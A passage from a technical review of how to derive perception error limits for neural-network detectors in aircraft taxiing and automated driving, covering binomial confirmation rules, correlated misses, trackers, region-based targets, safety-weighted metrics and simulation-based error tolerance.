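| 36 knots | 0.9 m | 0.05 s | 0 |

The other inputs matter just as much. If the pilot takes 4 seconds to react, the network gets two images. If the surface is slippery and the aircraft can slow at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 86 metres to stop, so a detector with a range of 85 metres cannot give enough warning. Pai describes 6 metres per second squared as the maximum deceleration, so the calculation assumes the best braking at the highest speed.

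The calculation also leaves very little time for processing. The twelfth image arrives between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds after the aircraft comes within range, so the computer has between 0.02 and 0.12 seconds to analyse it and raise the alert. The earlier classifier's requirements allow the network 0.1 seconds per image and the whole system 0.5 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds usually leaves time for only 11 images, and a delay of 0.5 seconds for only seven. The earlier classifier also had a range of 75 metres, which would leave time for only five images even with no delay. Its designers say they chose these numbers arbitrarily, which is reasonable in a demonstration. An engineer who reuses such a number should first check it with the stopping-distance calculation.

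### Six detections out of twelve

The target of one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours is lenient because the pilot, who should also see the sign, is still the main safeguard. The fault tree allows 4×10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit for each sign is 2×10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

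Pai kept these budgets but corrected the fault tree. The original treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working and the network fails to detect the sign.

The next step is Pai's confirmation rule of at least 6 detections in 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the binomial formula gives the probability that the system misses it:

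P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to m = 12

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways m misses can fall among 12 images, which is 792 for seven misses. The result equals the budget of 2×10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai chose a stricter limit of 0.1, at which the system would miss 5×10⁻⁵ of signs, a quarter of the budget.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the rule requires. The table applies the same formula to other rules. Its last column is for a network that also reports a non-existent sign in 5% of images, again independently.

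| Detections required in 12 images | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert in 12 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1×10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.08 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| 12 | 0.00002 | 2×10⁻¹⁶ |

Every row meets the same budget for missed signs, but the permitted miss rates differ by a factor of almost 30,000. A rule that accepts a single detection is easy for the network to satisfy but would raise constant false alerts. Pai considered rules requiring five, six or seven detections, which are sensible compromises, but did not calculate their false-alert rates. The analysis assumes the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and Pai concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

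The risk target, by contrast, has little effect on the permitted miss rate. A budget 100 times stricter, at 2×10⁻⁶ per sign, would lower the rate under the six-detection rule only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Seven misses have to coincide, so halving the chance of each one reduces the chance of all seven by a factor of 128. Checking that misses are independent matters more than settling the exact risk target, because the factor of 128 depends on that independence.

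The limit of 0.1 also holds only for 12 images. At the same error rate with 11 images, the system would miss 3×10⁻⁴ of signs, which is over budget. A speed of 32 knots or a half-second delay would leave seven images. The network would then have to find the sign in six of them, and the system would miss 15% of signs.

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had derived a more lenient requirement, a miss rate of up to 0.19 with five detections needed for confirmation. They used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. Unlike the binomial, it sets no upper limit on the number of events, so it can assign some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. According to Pai, they acknowledged that the binomial was more precise but gave little justification for their choices.

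The binomial formula puts the chance of missing a sign under their requirement at 4×10⁻⁴, twice the budget. Applying the Poisson distribution directly to the number of misses gives an even higher figure, about 2.5×10⁻³, so it doesn't obviously explain why the requirement is too lenient. The 4×10⁻⁴ matches the budget per flight before it was halved for two signs, though this may be a coincidence.

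Pai also limits the share of misses in any one set of 12 images to the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12: (1.2 + 1.04) ÷ 12 = 0.187. In whole numbers, this allows two misses per encounter, whereas the confirmation rule tolerates six. A network that misses exactly 10% of images, independently, would exceed the limit in 11% of encounters. Its miss rate would have to be about 1% for it to exceed the limit as rarely as the budget allows signs to be missed. The limit is therefore much stricter than the confirmation rule needs, and one standard deviation is a statistical convention with no connection to the hazard.

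### Misses with a lasting cause

The aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images, so each image shows the same sign in the same light, slightly larger. Whatever made the network miss the sign in one image will probably still be present in the next. The next table keeps the average miss rate at 0.1 and the rule at six detections out of 12, and changes only how the misses are distributed among signs.

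| Distribution of misses | Share of signs missed | Multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, 10% in every image | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between images of the same sign | 0.008 | 40 |
| 55% of images for one sign in ten, 5% for the others | 0.05 | 260 |
| Every image for one sign in ten, none for the others | 0.1 | 500 |

The second row uses the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1. Once the network has missed a sign in one image, the chance that it misses the same sign in another rises from 10% to 19%. Even with a correlation this small, the system exceeds its budget by a factor of 40.

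The budget allows very few signs with a lasting problem. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never detects it, the system misses at least 10⁻³ of signs, five times the budget. Yet those signs add no more than 0.001 to the average miss rate per image, a difference too small to distinguish from statistical noise in most tests.

Persistent errors occur in practice. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in two public datasets of recorded traffic. In one recording, a perception system had no detection matching a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 consecutive misses at that dataset's ten frames a second. If the system had missed the vehicle in half of all frames, independently, the chance of such a run would be about 10⁻⁴⁸. Kaul and colleagues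 chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such runs are, but it is enough to rule out independence as a general assumption.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss flight control software company Daedalean, explains where the two kinds of error come from. One kind comes from an isolated fault in what the network has learned, where changing a single pixel may be enough to restore the correct answer. These errors should be roughly independent from frame to frame. The other kind occurs when the network is working in conditions for which it had little training data, or in which the task is harder. A large error in one frame then makes a large error in the next more likely. The report recommends measuring average errors on subsets of the operating conditions to find such weak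 regions, because a good overall average can hide them.

Engineers can also use a different formula for each cause of error. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a template for the safety case of a perception component, uses the term "linking expression" for the formula that connects single-frame errors to dangerous sequences of them. In its example, a car turning left across traffic misjudges an oncoming car's position several times and so gets its speed wrong. If rain causes the errors, it may be reasonable to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. If the oncoming car's reflective paint causes them, the error will recur in every frame, so multiplying would be wrong.

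For runway signs, this means using the binomial formula for clean signs and counting every faded sign as missed. If one sign in 1,000 is faded, the total probability of a missed encounter is 0.00005 + 0.001, almost all of it from faded signs. Lowering the average miss rate on clean signs from 0.1 to 0.05 would barely change that total. The most useful requirement would therefore cover how the network handles faded signs or how often the airport repaints them.

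### Whether 0.1 is enough "by construction"

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends the binomial model on the grounds that it serves only to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic sequences of correlated images, and may not use the model to show that the component passes. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between that of a network that is always right and that of one that is consistently wrong. Requirements derived from random behaviour should therefore meet the safety target "by construction", and so should any network that meets or exceeds those requirements.

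The first part of the defence is sound, because engineers often use a simplified model to choose a design value and then test the real product. The second part depends on which requirements the network has to meet. Pai lists ten, and the first is that the component must miss fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of signs per taxi operation. A component that passes a proper test of this requirement meets the target, but only because the requirement restates the target.

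The argument fails without the per-encounter requirement. Suppose a network misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign and never misses the others. Its average miss rate is 0.1, which satisfies the limits on miss rate and recall. The confirmation program works as specified, yet the system exceeds its budget by a factor of 500. The limit of two misses per encounter would rule out this network if developers enforced it for every sign, but that limit is also a per-encounter requirement.

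Meeting the per-image limit isn't necessary either. Suppose a network misses every sign in the first six images, because the sign is still too small, and detects it in the next six. Its miss rate is 0.5, five times the limit, but the system confirms every sign. The 0.1 is best treated as a development target, a rough estimate of how good the network has to be if errors turn out to be mostly transient. A supplier's contract should also include the limit on missed encounters.

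Test reports need both figures for the same reason. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a paper on robots that track people with a single camera, recommends reporting the number of dangerous events that the system missed alongside the miss rate. It also recommends calculating the uncertainty over blocks of time. A thousand consecutive frames of one person contain far less information than a thousand frames of different people, so treating the consecutive frames as independent samples would make the result look much more certain than it is.

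### What a tracker changes

The sign detector only counts detections, whereas most automated vehicles use a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time and predicts where the object will be next. A tracker can remove some of the network's errors, but it also introduces delays and new errors.

A tracker helps mainly by bridging gaps in detection. The typical tracker in *STEAM & MoSAFE* keeps reporting an object until the detector has missed it a set number of times in a row. In a case described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, the tracker drops the vehicle after nine successive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of images, the chance of 14 in a row starting from any given image would be 10⁻¹⁴. But at ten images a second, 14 misses span only 1.4 seconds,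 and low sun or an unusual trailer could easily cause misses for that long.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* derives a limit for a similar situation by working backwards from the crash to the detector. In its example of a car braking for a stationary vehicle, missed detections cannot cause a collision if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of 150 frames. This limit is safe but conservative, because it doesn't account for the tracker's ability to bridge gaps. A detector with independent misses in 10% of frames would reach 19 misses in about one approach in six, although the tracker would bridge nearly all of them.

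The derivation assumes that the tracker never adds misses. This holds for the simplified tracker in the example, which reports an object as soon as the detector finds it. Many real trackers filter out false detections by waiting for several detections before accepting a new object. If a tracker requires three detections in a row, a network that finds the object in 90% of images needs 3.7 images on average, and one that finds it in half of them needs 14. At ten images a second, 14 images take 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the whole detection window in the aircraft example. Engineers need to include this delay in the time budget along with the processing time.

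The delay can also recur each time the tracker loses an object. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7. The collisions happened after the vehicle was detected again, when a per-image count would have scored the frames as correct. Losing an object's history also contributed to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

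Trackers can prolong false detections too. Kaul and colleagues found a tracker that kept a phantom object for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of the car. The braking needed to avoid it was gentle at any one moment but added up to a loss of 26 km/h. A tracker can also suppress a new object. If a pedestrian steps out from beside a parked car, the tracker may assign the new detections to the car it is already tracking and report no pedestrian.

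All of these effects depend on the tracker's settings. If the tracker keeps lost objects for longer, it bridges more gaps but also prolongs phantoms. Requiring more detections before accepting an object reduces phantoms but delays the response to real objects. Because a miss rate is valid only for the settings it was derived for, engineers have to derive it again whenever someone retunes the tracker.

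### The conditions a filter needs

Cima and colleagues favour a design in which a neural network processes single images and conventional algorithms handle everything that involves time, including tracking, because they consider it good practice to keep the part that is hardest to guarantee as small as possible. Filtering over time also keeps small error rates from building up. If a system acted on each frame separately and made independent errors in 1% of frames, it would make at least one error in 63% of 100-frame sequences.

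These calculations treat the network as an imperfect sensor whose output a filter then improves. The standard choice is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and combines the two, giving more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error. The standard analysis assumes that the sensor's errors average zero, have a known spread, and are uncorrelated over time. The errors need not be normally distributed, but the filter is guaranteed to be the best possible one only if they are.

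A simple average shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a network estimates the position of another aircraft with a typical error of 10 metres. If the errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the mean of 12 estimates of a stationary target has a typical error of 2.9 metres. But if the network always places the aircraft 10 metres too far to the left, the mean is still 10 metres off. The filter's output would look steady in both cases, so nobody could tell from its smoothness which kind of error it had.

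The usual guarantees for a trained network limit only its average error over all the inputs it may receive, so they do not show that these conditions hold. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether the errors average zero. If they do not, developers should correct the training data or, where that is impossible, identify the situations in which the network is consistently wrong and handle them differently.

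Some filters also use the network's confidence scores, which must then match how often its detections are correct. For example, about 70% of detections with a confidence of 70% should be correct. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that modern networks often don't meet this condition, although developers can rescale the scores after training.

They also say that the fault trees must account for the interaction between the network and the tracker, possibly including how it develops over time. This requirement is right, and it demands more than an ordinary AND gate, because a tracker's output depends on the network's earlier outputs. They did this analysis for a system that detects other aircraft, but the public edition of the report omits it as confidential. The omission is unfortunate because published examples of this step are rare.

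### From perception errors to time between collisions

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, connect perception errors to collisions without modelling encounters at all. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their basic formula is

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

A situation counts as dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a collision. The full model sums this product over error types, road types and speed ranges.

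Oboril and colleagues apply the calculation to severe collisions on German motorways. In 2019, human drivers there caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one accident every 130,000 hours. To find out how often cars are in danger, they used 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They counted a car as in danger if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing in on it and could reach it within five seconds.

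This was true 30.8% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 17.6% at 100 to 130 km/h and 11.5% above that. Weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, the average is 19.9%. (The paper also gives the average as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range, and its results use 0.199.) To stay within one collision per million hours, the car may therefore make at most 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199 = 5×10⁻⁶ severe perception errors per hour.

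The model multiplies the two quantities as though they were independent, which is doubtful because heavy rain can both hide vehicles and make drivers brake. Even if every perception error happened in a dangerous situation, though, the requirement would be at most five times stricter, because the collision rate could not exceed the error rate. By contrast, assuming that successive images are independent can make a result wrong by a factor of 2,000, as the first and last rows of the table of signs show.

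A bigger problem with the model is that it treats every frame as a new situation. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how long an error lasts. In their example, one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the first is far more dangerous.

In their test on real data, a lidar-based detector had three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one event gives 2.1 errors per hour and a collision about every 2.3 hours. Neither figure describes a real car, because the detector was an academic one and the calculation assumes that every missed vehicle was standing still while the car approached at the speed limit.

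The treatment of time also explains most of the difference between this requirement and Pai's. At ten images a second, 5×10⁻⁶ errors per hour is about 10⁻¹⁰ per image, a rate too low for any test of single images to confirm, whereas Pai permits 10⁻¹. The two systems' different risk targets account for only a small part of the gap. If a collision required ten successive misses, and misses were independent, then with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the probability of such a run starting at any given image would be 10⁻¹⁰. The motorway requirement would then be about as lenient as the one for runway signs.

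## Targets that differ by object class and by region

A limit on the average miss rate treats every pedestrian, car and sign as part of one population. Suppose a detector may miss 1% of objects. Of the objects it meets, 95% are easy, such as cars in daylight, and 5% are hard, such as pedestrians half hidden by parked vans. If it misses 0.5% of the easy objects and 10.5% of the hard ones, its overall miss rate is

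0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%

The detector passes, although it misses 10.5% of hard objects. Those misses may do little harm if the objects are on a distant pavement, but if they are in the vehicle's path, that is the miss rate that matters for the hazard.

The average miss rate can also fall without making anyone safer. Halving the miss rate on easy objects lowers the overall rate to 0.76%, but the system still misses as many hidden pedestrians as before. Engineers therefore need separate limits for the objects and places that matter to each hazard, and a defensible way to choose them.

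### From a hazardous behaviour to a metric

*The missing link*, by Salay and colleagues, describes the most complete method for this. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and ends with error counts on single frames. They demonstrate it on a lidar-based detector in a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and approaches a stopped car.

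Engineers first take a hazardous behaviour from the vehicle's hazard analysis. In this example, the car stops braking for long enough to hit a stopped car. They then define the situation in which this behaviour leads to a crash. The car is about 35 metres from the stopped car, close enough that it must start braking to stop comfortably 4 metres short.

Salay and colleagues then work out which sequences of perception errors would cause the behaviour. The detector could miss the stopped car, or the system could misjudge its position or speed. They analyse only missed detections. A crash again requires at least 14 misses: nine before the tracker drops the car, and five more to interrupt the braking for 0.48 seconds, the shortest dangerous interruption they found from physics and simulation. Some sequences of 14 misses are harmless, for example when the misses are spread out, but Salay and colleagues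 cautiously count all such sequences as crashes.

The fourth step is to split the situation by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as rain, lighting or reflective paint. The example uses only one condition, crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. The last step gives what Salay and colleagues call a risk-aware performance metric. Among frames that meet the condition and have a car ahead, it is the share in which the detector misses the nearest car ahead. The metric excludes errors on all other objects.

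| Scene | Frames tested | Nearest car missed | Upper bound, 99% confidence | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15×10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06×10⁻³ |

The last column shows the binomial formula applied to the upper bounds, for the longest possible approach of 55 frames. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the chance of a crash is at most 1×10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and arrive at 2.2×10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which at 40 km/h is one crash in about 125 hours of driving.

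Engineers can run the calculation in reverse to get a requirement. If they allocate 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour to this pattern and there are 80 approaches an hour, the probability of a crash on each approach can be at most 1.25×10⁻⁹. By the binomial formula, the detector can then miss the nearest car ahead in at most about 3% of frames. Unlike an overall miss rate, this limit can be traced to a hazard. But it assumes independent errors, and a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame, so unusual cars need their own limit.

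### Drawing the region in which errors count

A pattern such as "nearest car ahead" identifies one object. For the rest of the scene, engineers usually define a region around the vehicle and apply strict limits only inside it. The simplest region is a circle whose radius is the vehicle's stopping distance. The circle grows with the vehicle's speed but does not depend on how other road users are moving, so it includes a nearby car that is driving away but may exclude a more distant one that is approaching fast.

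Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, use reachability analysis instead. They describe each arrangement of two vehicles with five numbers: the other vehicle's relative position in two dimensions, its relative heading, and the two vehicles' speeds. They start with every arrangement in which the vehicles overlap and work backwards in time, at each step adding the arrangements from which some combination of steering and acceleration could still produce a collision before the automated car has stopped. This computation is done once and takes 228 seconds. Looking up each object then takes 4.5 milliseconds.

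A zone is complete if it contains every dangerous object and sound if it contains nothing else. Completeness is essential because the requirement would not cover a dangerous object left outside the zone. An unsound zone only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

Topan and colleagues give an example requirement that the system must not report a non-existent vehicle that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. In nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded traffic, one detector reported 4,644 non-existent vehicles. Of these, 305 counted as dangerous under the stopping-distance circle but only 35 under the reachability zone, and 13 of those 35 were outside the circle. (A second table in the paper implies 327 for the circle.) By this definition, the circle was therefore both too large and incomplete. Topan and colleagues left missed objects,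 pedestrians and cyclists to later work.

Their zone also treats the surroundings as open ground, with no kerbs or barriers. This keeps the zone complete and avoids the need for a map of the road edges, which would have to come from costly labelling or from a perception system that itself needs validating. But leaving out the road can make a region too broad to be useful. Kaul and colleagues tested which missed vehicles could matter using a different reachability test, also without lanes, and it kept 98% of the missed vehicles. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated as requiring hard braking were off the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A narrower test, which assumed that each vehicle would follow a single predicted path, kept only 2% but could overlook a vehicle about to turn. A "miss rate for relevant vehicles" would describe almost entirely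 different vehicles under the two tests.

Information about the road or the car's plans can narrow the region. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes earlier work by Lyssenko and others, who assumed that the car stays in its lane and used a map to calculate where it could go. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023) takes the car's manoeuvre into account, which shrinks the zones by up to 76% while keeping them complete.

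Road geometry can also add regions that the stopping distance would leave out. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) cites work in which Ye and Wang derive detection ranges and angles from the shape of motorway entrances. For example, if a car joins at 80 km/h and traffic approaches from behind at 130 km/h, the gap closes by about 14 metres a second. If the merge takes six seconds, the car needs a clear view at least 83 metres back, however quickly it can stop. Ferreira and Fallahi also require each region to meet its own minimum, so excellent coverage ahead cannot make up for a blind side.

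Pedestrians need an area of a different shape, because they can turn or stop abruptly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a roughly circular area that a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second. It classes a pedestrian as critical if this area overlaps the one the car could reach. It also classes anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance as critical.

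They compared this rule and six existing ones with labels for pedestrians in simulated accidents. The existing rules had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.06 to 0.39. Time to collision, the most widely used, was right about 99% of the pedestrians it marked as critical but found only 3% of those labelled critical. The new rule scored 0.57 and still missed more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical. The comparison also favours the new rule, since the labels seem to come from a similar calculation of where pedestrians and cars could go. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that criticality has no standard definition, so nobody has an independent set of correct labels.

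### Class targets from severity and from the system's response

Object classes can need different error limits because collisions with them differ in severity. In the factor chain of ISO 21448, the permitted error rate is inversely proportional to the probability of serious harm. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) takes such probabilities from statistical models of real accidents. The model for pedestrians uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age, and the model for people in vehicles uses the relative speed and the direction of impact.

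According to the pedestrian model, a 40-year-old has a 0.7% chance of dying when hit at 30 km/h and a 4.8% chance at 50 km/h. If the budget limits deaths and everything else is equal, the detector can miss pedestrians only about one-seventh as often on the faster road. For an 80-year-old hit at 50 km/h, the chance of dying is 29%. A detector can hardly have a separate limit for each age, so engineers must base the limit on either an average pedestrian or a frail one.

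Limits on classification errors should depend on how each error changes what the vehicle does. With the 40 mph sign from Hawkins and colleagues, for example, two networks might each misread 10 of 1,000 signs. The first reads nine as 30 and one as 70, while the second reads one as 30 and nine as 70. Both are 99% accurate, but the second is nine times as likely to make the car speed up, and the car needs about three times as much distance to brake from 70 mph as from 40. A useful requirement would therefore set a strict limit on reading the sign as a higher number and a looser one on reading it as a lower number. The looser limit still matters because a car that slows to 30 for no reason may be hit from behind.

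By the same reasoning, some distinctions aren't needed. If the car brakes the same way for a pedestrian and a cyclist, confusing the two may do no harm, and one limit can cover both. But if the software predicts movement from the class, it may predict walking pace for a cyclist it has classified as a pedestrian, and the car may brake too late. Engineers have to look at the rest of the system before deciding which confusions to restrict.

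### Do safety-weighted metrics predict collisions?

Several groups include severity, distance or direction in a single detection score. Such a score is useful only if vehicles whose detectors score well on it also crash less.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that each predicted box, seen from the car, should cover the whole object and be no further away than the object is. Ordinary scores penalise placing a truck a metre too far away as much as placing it a metre too near, although the first error could cause a crash and the second causes early braking. Their metric averages a score for these two conditions with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall with errors in position, size, heading and speed. In simulation, the combined metric had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with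 0.806 for the standard score and 0.699 for mean average precision.

The choice of metric affects how much better one design looks than another. In one benchmark, adding roadside sensors to a car's lidar raised average precision for objects visible from the car from 57.0% to 67.5%. When Liao and colleagues gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car, average precision rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the system with roadside sensors tended to place objects slightly too far away.

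They also used this weighting to train a model that both perceives and plans. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision in recorded traffic fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The standard detection score dropped by about one percentage point, so a team selecting models by that score would have chosen the one with more collisions.

However, ordinary metrics may already predict collisions well. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car. Average precision correlated at 0.903 with the number of collisions, and weighting objects by closeness raised the correlation to 0.955. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 0.74 to 0.97, so the improvement may be due to chance. The study also covered only eight detector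 designs, each at two stages of training, and one planner.

More elaborate metrics did worse. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a comparison between what a planner does given the detected objects and what it does given the true ones, which should discount errors that don't affect driving. But the two planner-based measures that Schreier and colleagues tested correlated with collisions at only 0.77 and 0.65. Until someone repeats the comparison with other planners, simple weighting by distance looks like the better choice.

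Rankings can also depend on the dataset. Kaul and colleagues score each phantom object by how much speed the car would lose braking for it. On nuScenes, one system produced fewer phantom cars than another, but its total speed loss was 50% higher because its phantoms lasted longer. On a second dataset, the same system's total loss was less than half the other's. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth investigating, not for certification.

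Even a high correlation does not provide a requirement, because it shows which detector is likely to lead to fewer crashes but not whether that detector is safe enough. Liao and colleagues try to address this by estimating that roadside sensors would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The estimate assumes a spread of 5 percentage points in detection scores, and a spread of 10 would halve the benefit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which penalises missed objects within calculated safe distances, also cautions that its score does not guarantee a safe system. ISCaP is more useful for setting limits because its metrics are part of a calculation that includes how often the situation arises.

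### The cost of each extra category

Three object classes, four distance bands, three kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting make 72 combinations. Dividing the risk budget among them need not make the limits stricter. If every combination keeps the original limit of, say, one missed encounter in two million, the total still meets the target. But to be equally confident about each combination, the team needs as much data for each as it previously needed for all of them together, which is 72 times as much in total. Some combinations, such as cyclists in fog at night, are also very hard to find.

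In the stopped-car example, splitting thin data made the same detector look about ten times worse. Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes because they expected more misses there, but the detector missed slightly fewer cars, about three in 67 frames. With so few frames, the upper bound on the miss rate was 11%, and crowded scenes supplied 89% of the estimated chance of a dangerous sequence. Pooling the two groups lowers the estimate from 1×10⁻⁴ to about 1×10⁻⁵.

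Pooling isn't always right, though, because three misses in 67 frames are consistent with crowded scenes being twice as difficult as ordinary ones, and a pooled figure would hide that. It makes sense to collect more crowded scenes before deciding. A split is easier to justify when the hazard, the vehicle's response or the cause of the errors differs than when the dataset merely has a convenient label.

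Weights avoid some of this burden by combining all the categories in one score, but somebody has to choose them. *EPSM* converts injury probabilities into severities between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h, a 40-year-old pedestrian gets 0.64 and an 80-year-old gets 0.74, although the older person is six times as likely to die. The score then counts the worst miss 16 times and the next worst four times. If a detector misses one of ten equally critical 40-year-olds, it scores 0.63 with these multipliers and 0.94 without them. The injury models come from accident data, but the metric's designers chose the two multipliers by hand. A contract that required a score of at least 0.9 would accept or reject this detector depending on that choice.

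## Simulation and model checking that measure how much error a system tolerates

The calculations so far derive the detector's requirements from an accepted rate of harm. Engineers can also start from the detector, by giving a simulated vehicle perfect perception and then adding larger and larger errors until the vehicle does something unsafe. The largest error at which it stays safe becomes the requirement.

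The simulation has to be closed-loop, which means that each error changes what the vehicle does and therefore what its sensors record next. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian for half a second is seven metres closer by the time it detects them. The planner-based metrics that Schreier and colleagues tested don't capture this effect because they only compare two plans for the same scene.

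The car in the first example needs 33 metres to stop from that speed. If its controller brakes when the measured distance to a pedestrian falls to 40 metres, the car can still stop in time as long as the detector overestimates that distance by no more than 7 metres. Braking at 45 metres raises this tolerance to 12 metres. The tolerance depends on the controller as well as the road and the speed, so engineers have to measure it again whenever they change the controller.

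### Errors injected into a simulated drive

Singh, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a general version of this method in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*. They say that perception requirements usually come from experts' experience and are the same for all driving conditions. Yet a car needs to know its position more accurately at a busy junction than on an empty country road. In a pedestrian zone, high recall alone may be enough, while on a motorway the car also needs high precision.

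Their method starts with a safety goal from the hazard analysis, such as preventing unintended acceleration or braking, and a set of scenarios that test it. Each scenario specifies the road, the weather, and the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and manoeuvres. Singh and colleagues use only scenarios that a standard driver model handles safely. At each time step, the simulator adds an error to the true state of the surrounding objects and passes the result to the planner. The planner steers or brakes, and the simulator advances the scene to the next step. A run is safe if the car never comes within a set distance of another object.

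Each run tests one sequence of errors, and the engineers want the boundary between the safe sequences and the unsafe ones, which Singh and colleagues call the safe contour. It is very expensive to find. A ten-second scenario with ten steps a second and a single position error per step has 100 quantities to vary, and trying ten values of each would take 10¹⁰⁰ runs. Singh and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work:

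- Exclude errors that a simple check would catch, such as a car in the sky.
- Vary only the objects that could collide with the car.
- Skip runs that should turn out like an earlier one.
- Use a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest object, to steer the search towards the boundary.
- Pass object positions straight to the planner without simulating images, which they expect to be 100 to 1,000 times faster.

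They also suggest finding the limit for each error while the others are zero. These limits help bound the search, but they can't all serve as requirements at once. The car that brakes at 40 metres has about 7 metres to spare. It can tolerate locating the pedestrian 5 metres too far away, or missing four images, which delays braking by 5.6 metres. If both happen in the same encounter, it stops too late.

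The final step summarises the contour in a few parameters: the permitted error in the car's own position, lengthwise and sideways, and three distances (ahead, behind and to the side) within which the perception system must find every object. A junction could then have a longer side distance than a motorway. Singh and colleagues report no experiments, so they give no values for these parameters. They also leave open how to combine the results of different scenarios. Taking the strictest value would be safe for those scenarios, but it would bring back the single conservative requirement that they wanted to replace.

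### A year of motorway driving in six states

Simulating individual drives is a slow way to estimate the accident rate, because nearly every drive ends safely. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a much coarser model. Its authors work at City, University of London and Intel, and two of them also wrote the model of time between collisions described earlier.

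In the model, a car is always in one of six states. It may be driving normally, reacting to a danger that isn't there, or in a dangerous situation that it has recognised, overlooked or recognised late. The sixth state is an accident, which ends the run. The car moves between states at random, with set probabilities and average durations. For example, an overlooked situation may pass harmlessly, lead to an accident or be recognised late.

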